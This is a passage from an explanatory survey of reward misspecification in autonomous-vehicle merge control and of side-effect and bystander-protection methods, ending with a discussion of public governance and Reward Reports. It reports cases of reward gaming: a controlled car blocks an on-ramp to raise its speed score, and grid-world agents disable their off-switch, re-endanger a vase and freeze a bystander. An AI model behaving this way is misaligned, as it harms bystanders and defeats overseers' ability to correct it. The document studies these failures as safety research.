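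Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly object that if the base policy is poor, a strong penalty keeps the trained policy poor, while a weak one lets it exploit the faulty reward. There may be no strength in between that gives good results, in which case they argue that the designer has to change the reward itself.

The penalty reduced performance only modestly in the merge experiment, where the best policy achieved 84% of the possible improvement. But people already know how to merge, while few keep the large gap in dense traffic that a car needs to absorb stop-and-go waves, so the same penalty could remove much of the benefit there. A designer could instead use a hand-written controller such as FollowerStopper as the base policy, since the method doesn't require a human one.

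### Repairing the reward from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the designer's formula and add a correction:

repaired reward = proxy reward + correction

A neural network learns the correction to the reward from choices between pairs of simulated runs. Each round starts by training a policy on the current reward. Someone then chooses the better run in each pair, where one run is by this policy and the other is by a reference policy, such as human-like driving. The network adjusts the correction to fit these choices, and the next round trains a new policy on the corrected reward.

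The method assumes that people choose more reliably when the difference is larger:

probability of choosing run A = 1 / (1 + e^(B − A))

Here A and B are the total rewards of the two runs. Many corrections could explain the same choices, so the training adds two restrictions. The correction should stay near zero for both runs when the proxy already ranks the pair correctly. When the proxy ranks the pair wrongly, the correction should stay near zero for the better run, so the worse run's reward has to fall.

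In the on-ramp example, the proxy reward is 28.6 per step for blocking the ramp and 25 for merging. A person who watches both runs chooses merging. A correction of −5 whenever a car stands on the ramp lowers the score for blocking to 23.6 and leaves merging at 25. The designer doesn't need to anticipate that cars might stop there, because this behavior appears when the faulty policy is run.

In the traffic simulation, each round used 19 runs from each policy and compared every possible pair, for a total of 361 choices. The repaired reward led to better traffic than the human-like reference policy. After two rounds, the method did about as well as one that learned the whole reward from comparisons without using the designer's formula.

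In three other simulations, the repair method beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round. It did not do so in the traffic simulation, even with nine repetitions, although no alternative significantly beat it after the first round of choices. The traffic results show that comparisons can repair the speed reward, but not that this method is the best way to use them.

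New policies trained from scratch on the corrected traffic reward also did well, and longer training didn't bring the problem back. This is encouraging because a small correction might only have moved the fault elsewhere. The method worked even with a reference policy that acted at random, so it depends less on good human driving than a penalty on D does.

However, a program made the choices in this experiment, not people. It chose using the true reward, with some random errors. Real people would easily notice a blocked ramp in a replay, but they might not see that dozens of drivers each lost a few seconds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested less reliable choices only in a small grid puzzle. Performance fell there when they doubled the noise, a change that would, for example, reduce the program's accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%.

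## What methods protect bystanders whom the reward leaves out?

Comparing simulated runs helps people repair a reward only if they notice the harm, and harm to bystanders is easy to miss. A bystander is someone the system affects who neither chose it nor can instruct it, such as a driver stuck behind a controlled car on a ramp. Researchers have proposed general penalties that a designer can add to a reward without listing everyone it might harm. They have tested these penalties mostly in small grid worlds, where a program moves one square at a time, so the effect on a blocked ramp has to be calculated. That effect depends mainly on whose options the penalty measures and what the designer compares the car's behaviour with.

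### Penalising lost options

Researchers call an unintended change that a program makes during its task a side effect. A typical example is a robot that breaks a vase because the vase stands on the shortest path and the reward doesn't mention vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty for moving the world away from a baseline, which is the situation the designer compares it with:

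reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

deviation = average over all situations of max(0, reach from the baseline − reach from the present situation)

The designer chooses the weight β. The reach of a situation is γᴺ, where γ is a discount factor and N is the number of steps the program needs to get there, or 0 if the situation has become impossible. Breaking a vase puts every situation with that vase intact out of reach, and breaking a hundred vases rules out many more, so the penalty grows with the damage.

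A simpler penalty, based only on whether the program can still return to the baseline, is the same for every irreversible change. In one test world, a box blocks the way and every route to the goal moves it irreversibly. Since every route incurred the same penalty, the program took the shortest one and pushed the box into a corner, where nobody could move it again. With relative reachability, the program pushed the box aside and left it movable.

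Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure goals instead of situations:

penalty = sum over goals of |value still attainable after the action − value still attainable after doing nothing|

reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

The scale is the total value attainable after doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the program is. Each "goal" is an auxiliary reward that gives every situation a random score. Random goals work well because an action such as wedging a crate into a corner interferes with many of them. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 goals, but as few as five were enough. If λ was above 1, the program never finished tasks that ended the run, because finishing left it unable to pursue the other goals.

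The penalty counts gains as well as losses. If it counted only losses, a program could disable its own off-switch without penalty, because staying switched on gives it more options. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that the penalty can also discourage improvements.

### The baseline decides what counts as harm

Turner and colleagues tested several baselines in five grid worlds. The "never acted" baseline compares the present with a world in which the program did nothing from the start. The "stepwise" baseline takes everything the program has already done as given and compares its next action with doing nothing.

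| What the program should avoid | No penalty | Starting situation | Never acted | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |

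When the baseline was the starting situation, the program interfered with other people's activities to keep the world as it was. When the baseline was what would have happened if the program had never acted, it saved a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase broke in that baseline. The stepwise baseline passed every test, but only when the program had a perfect model of its world and could look several steps ahead. A version that learned without such a model disabled its off-switch.

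A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), describes a weakness in the stepwise baseline. In its example, a program opens a door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The program is penalized when it opens the door, but from then on doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so it has no reason to close the door. The paper recommends starting the baseline at the beginning of the run instead.

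A car stopped on a ramp raises the same problem. Once it has stopped, doing nothing means staying there:

| Baseline | What would have happened | Does the blocked ramp count as harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The car does nothing from now on | It stays where it is | No |
| The car was never on the road | The ramp is clear | Yes, but so does any ordinary merge that slows somebody down |
| An ordinary human drives the car | It merges and clears the ramp | Yes |

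It is unclear what doing nothing means for a moving car. If it means leaving the pedals and steering wheel alone, the car soon runs off the road. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car would incur no penalty by comparison. They suggest a baseline such as following the road, but note that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on the method of Turner and colleagues, calls its point of comparison "a distinguished baseline action", so a designer could choose something more suitable than doing nothing.

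The route-choice studies calculate marginal cost against a baseline without the car. This baseline captures all the harm the car does to other people, which is useful for setting a toll but makes every car on a busy road look harmful. The ordinary human driver is a better standard for blame, since people on a ramp can reasonably expect the car ahead to merge. *Correlated Proxies* uses the same reference to limit how far training can move a policy. But human drivers also tailgate and cause stop-and-go waves, and a controlled car that did the same would count as harmless by this standard.

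### Whose options does the penalty measure?

Even with a human driver as the baseline, these penalties would hardly affect the stopped car, because they measure only what the car itself can still do. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is a destination 40 seconds away, and γ is 0.99 per second. The goal is worth 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.669 if the car sets off now and 0.662 if it waits another second. With Turner and colleagues' usual λ of 0.67, the scaled penalty is about 0.007 per second, whereas blocking the ramp in the earlier example earned 3.6 more points per step than merging. The driver behind loses the whole 0.669 if the car never moves, but the penalty doesn't include that driver's loss.

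In the test with the pacing person, the penalty protected that person only because bumping into them removed them from the grid, which changed what the program could achieve. Delaying a driver on a ramp, however, does not change what the car in front can achieve.

Rewarding a program for keeping its own future options open can lead it to interfere with other people. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The program was rewarded for being able to complete future tasks, some of which involved the dish, so it took the dish off the belt in every run. When the reward left out tasks that would have become impossible anyway, the program left the dish alone. In a version that used a neural network to estimate the future rewards, the same change reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per run. A car rewarded for keeping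 its own options open might similarly gain by keeping other cars off the highway, where they would take up room.

### Adding other people's future to the reward

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, count what others will still be able to achieve. When the program finishes its task, it receives

final reward = α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × expected future return of the others

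The designer supplies a list of possible returns, each with a probability, and doesn't need to know exactly who will come along. The weights α₁ and α₂ set the balance between the program and everyone else, much as the angle does in social value orientation.

This version has a flaw in traffic because the reward includes the others' return only when the program finishes, which never happens if the car stands on the ramp forever. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can give a program a reason to avoid finishing. They prove that the problem disappears if every step has a negative reward and there is no discounting, but this proof doesn't cover a reward for average speed, which is positive at every step.

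Their other version suits a ramp better because it adds the other agents' expected reward at every step, while everyone is acting. They tested it in a grid world where a learning agent and an agent that follows fixed rules each need the same key to build a box.

| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
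| Between 0.011 and 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key takes one point from the first agent and saves the second 90, so giving the second agent's reward a weight of just over 1/90 is enough to make returning it worthwhile. A car stopped on a ramp is like the agent that leaves with the key, because a small effort would spare others a large loss. The trade-off is less favourable on a busy highway, where merging also slows many other drivers.

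For such conflicts, the paper offers two alternatives to the expected total. One counts only the person who ends up worst off. The other gives no credit for making people better off than they were at the start, so only losses matter. Suppose blocking the ramp saves 20 highway drivers 6.7 seconds each and delays one driver on the ramp by two minutes:

| What the reward counts | Score for blocking, compared with merging | Better choice for the others |
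|---|---|---|
| Everybody's gains and losses | 20 × 6.7 − 120 = +14 | Block |
| The worst-off driver | −120 | Merge |
| Losses only | −120 | Merge |

Either alternative therefore keeps other people's small savings from outweighing the lone driver's loss. A large enough reward for the car itself can still override that protection. The losses-only version also depends on when the run starts. If the car is already standing on the ramp when the run starts, the driver behind is no worse off at the end, so the reward includes no loss.

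Protecting one bystander can also burden another. In one example, a program with a strong incentive to protect a neighbour's garden built a fence around it, which forced a third agent to take a longer route.

All these versions need a realistic estimate of what other people want, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did not address how to get one. Estimating this is easier on a ramp than in most places, since nearly everyone there wants to get onto the highway. Estimating how much a minute matters to each person is harder.

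### Measuring bystanders' control

A newer approach avoids guessing what bystanders want. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure how much a bystander's actions still influence what happens next, a quantity called empowerment. Technically, it is the mutual information between a person's next few actions and the situation that results:

loss of control = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

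Suppose a driver on a ramp is equally likely to merge ahead of the next highway car, merge behind it, or wait. Each choice leads to a different situation, so the driver's empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Behind a stopped car, every choice leaves the driver in the same place, so empowerment is zero. The measure would be less useful for slow traffic in a single lane, because drivers there have few choices even when traffic is moving well.

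Yang and colleagues trained assistants to help one user on a five-by-five grid that also contained a bystander. The training reward did not include the bystander. The table shows how often the bystander lost control, in 100 random layouts per row:

| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
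| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The last row shows how much the reward matters once a system can stop people directly. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-serving assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistant's reward already allowed for a bystander who moves at random. In other layouts, an assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there, much as the controlled car did on the ramp.

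Whether a bystander counts as worse off also depends on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box. This counted as a loss because the baseline was an assistant that acted at random and sometimes freed the bystander. If the baseline had been an assistant that does nothing, leaving the box alone would have counted as no change.

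In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues gave the user's and the bystander's empowerment equal weight. The new assistant increased the bystander's control in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The researchers note that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise, so somebody has to choose the weights.

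### Who should decide on a public road?

The weights and the baseline determine how long one driver may wait for the sake of others. Passengers who dislike an operator's choice can use another service, but a driver behind the car is not a customer, cannot give or refuse consent in the seconds available, and can opt out only by staying off the road. Bystanders can therefore have a say only through some public process.

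Gilbert (2022), in *Sociotechnical Specification for the Broader Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles*, summarises a proposal for one, written with four co-authors who include Cathy Wu of the Flow project. A sociotechnical specification means working out a fleet's design together with its political and economic setting. It sorts open questions into three kinds, which could apply to a ramp as follows:

| Kind of question | Meaning | Possible example at a ramp |
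|---|---|---|
| Technical | Engineers only have to build and control it | Detecting that a controlled car is blocking the way |
| Sociotechnical | Somebody must define it further or justify controlling it | The longest acceptable wait |
| Social | People have not agreed on what it means | How much priority highway traffic deserves |

Companies already send regulators reports of crashes and disengagements (moments when the automated system hands over control). Gilbert argues that these reports leave out how fleets change the flow of traffic, and expects that fleets will have to become public utilities or answer to public officials.

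*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) argues more forcefully for public control. If one company's fleet covers a whole city, that company in effect decides which burdens the public must bear, and the people affected may be unable to predict or assess them. The paper calls unaccountable training on public roads "a proprietary claim on public infrastructure".

The opposing argument is that operators know their systems best. They have the data and simulators, and could adjust routes and prices much faster than a city can change its laws. This argument has some merit. The CIRCLES researchers discovered that their low-speed controller saved fuel by slowing free-flowing traffic, which an official who saw only the fuel figures would have missed. Even *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* accepts that preparing the data for such systems far exceeds the expertise of traditional regulators.

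But the paper replies that no company has a complete list of what matters on a city's roads, and that what counts as a good outcome should be decided politically. The reply is convincing on that point, because knowing how a fleet will behave helps an operator predict who will wait but gives it no special authority to decide who should wait. It would be sensible for a public authority to set the baseline and the longest acceptable waits, and for operators to design rewards that meet both and publish the results.

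The same paper warns that public control can lead to regulatory capture, in which agencies redesign roads around a dominant fleet's sensors and software. At a four-way stop, for instance, cars that respond only to the distance of other vehicles would ignore a pedestrian's gaze or a driver's hand signal, and the city might then ask people to adapt to the cars.

To make oversight possible, the paper proposes that operators publish a Reward Report. It would describe the reward and the alternatives they rejected, and include measures of behaviour the reward leaves out, ways for affected people to seek redress, and a log of later changes. For a merge controller, one obvious measure would be how long cars wait on the ramp. A report can't prevent harm by itself, but it would give a driver or a city evidence that the operator knew about the waits.

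Current policy debates focus more on the size of fleets than on their objectives. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, the US Congress has been debating a cap on the number of robotaxis and a per-mile fee. A cap would limit how many drivers a bad reward could affect. The fee would not discourage a car from blocking a ramp, because a stopped car covers no miles.
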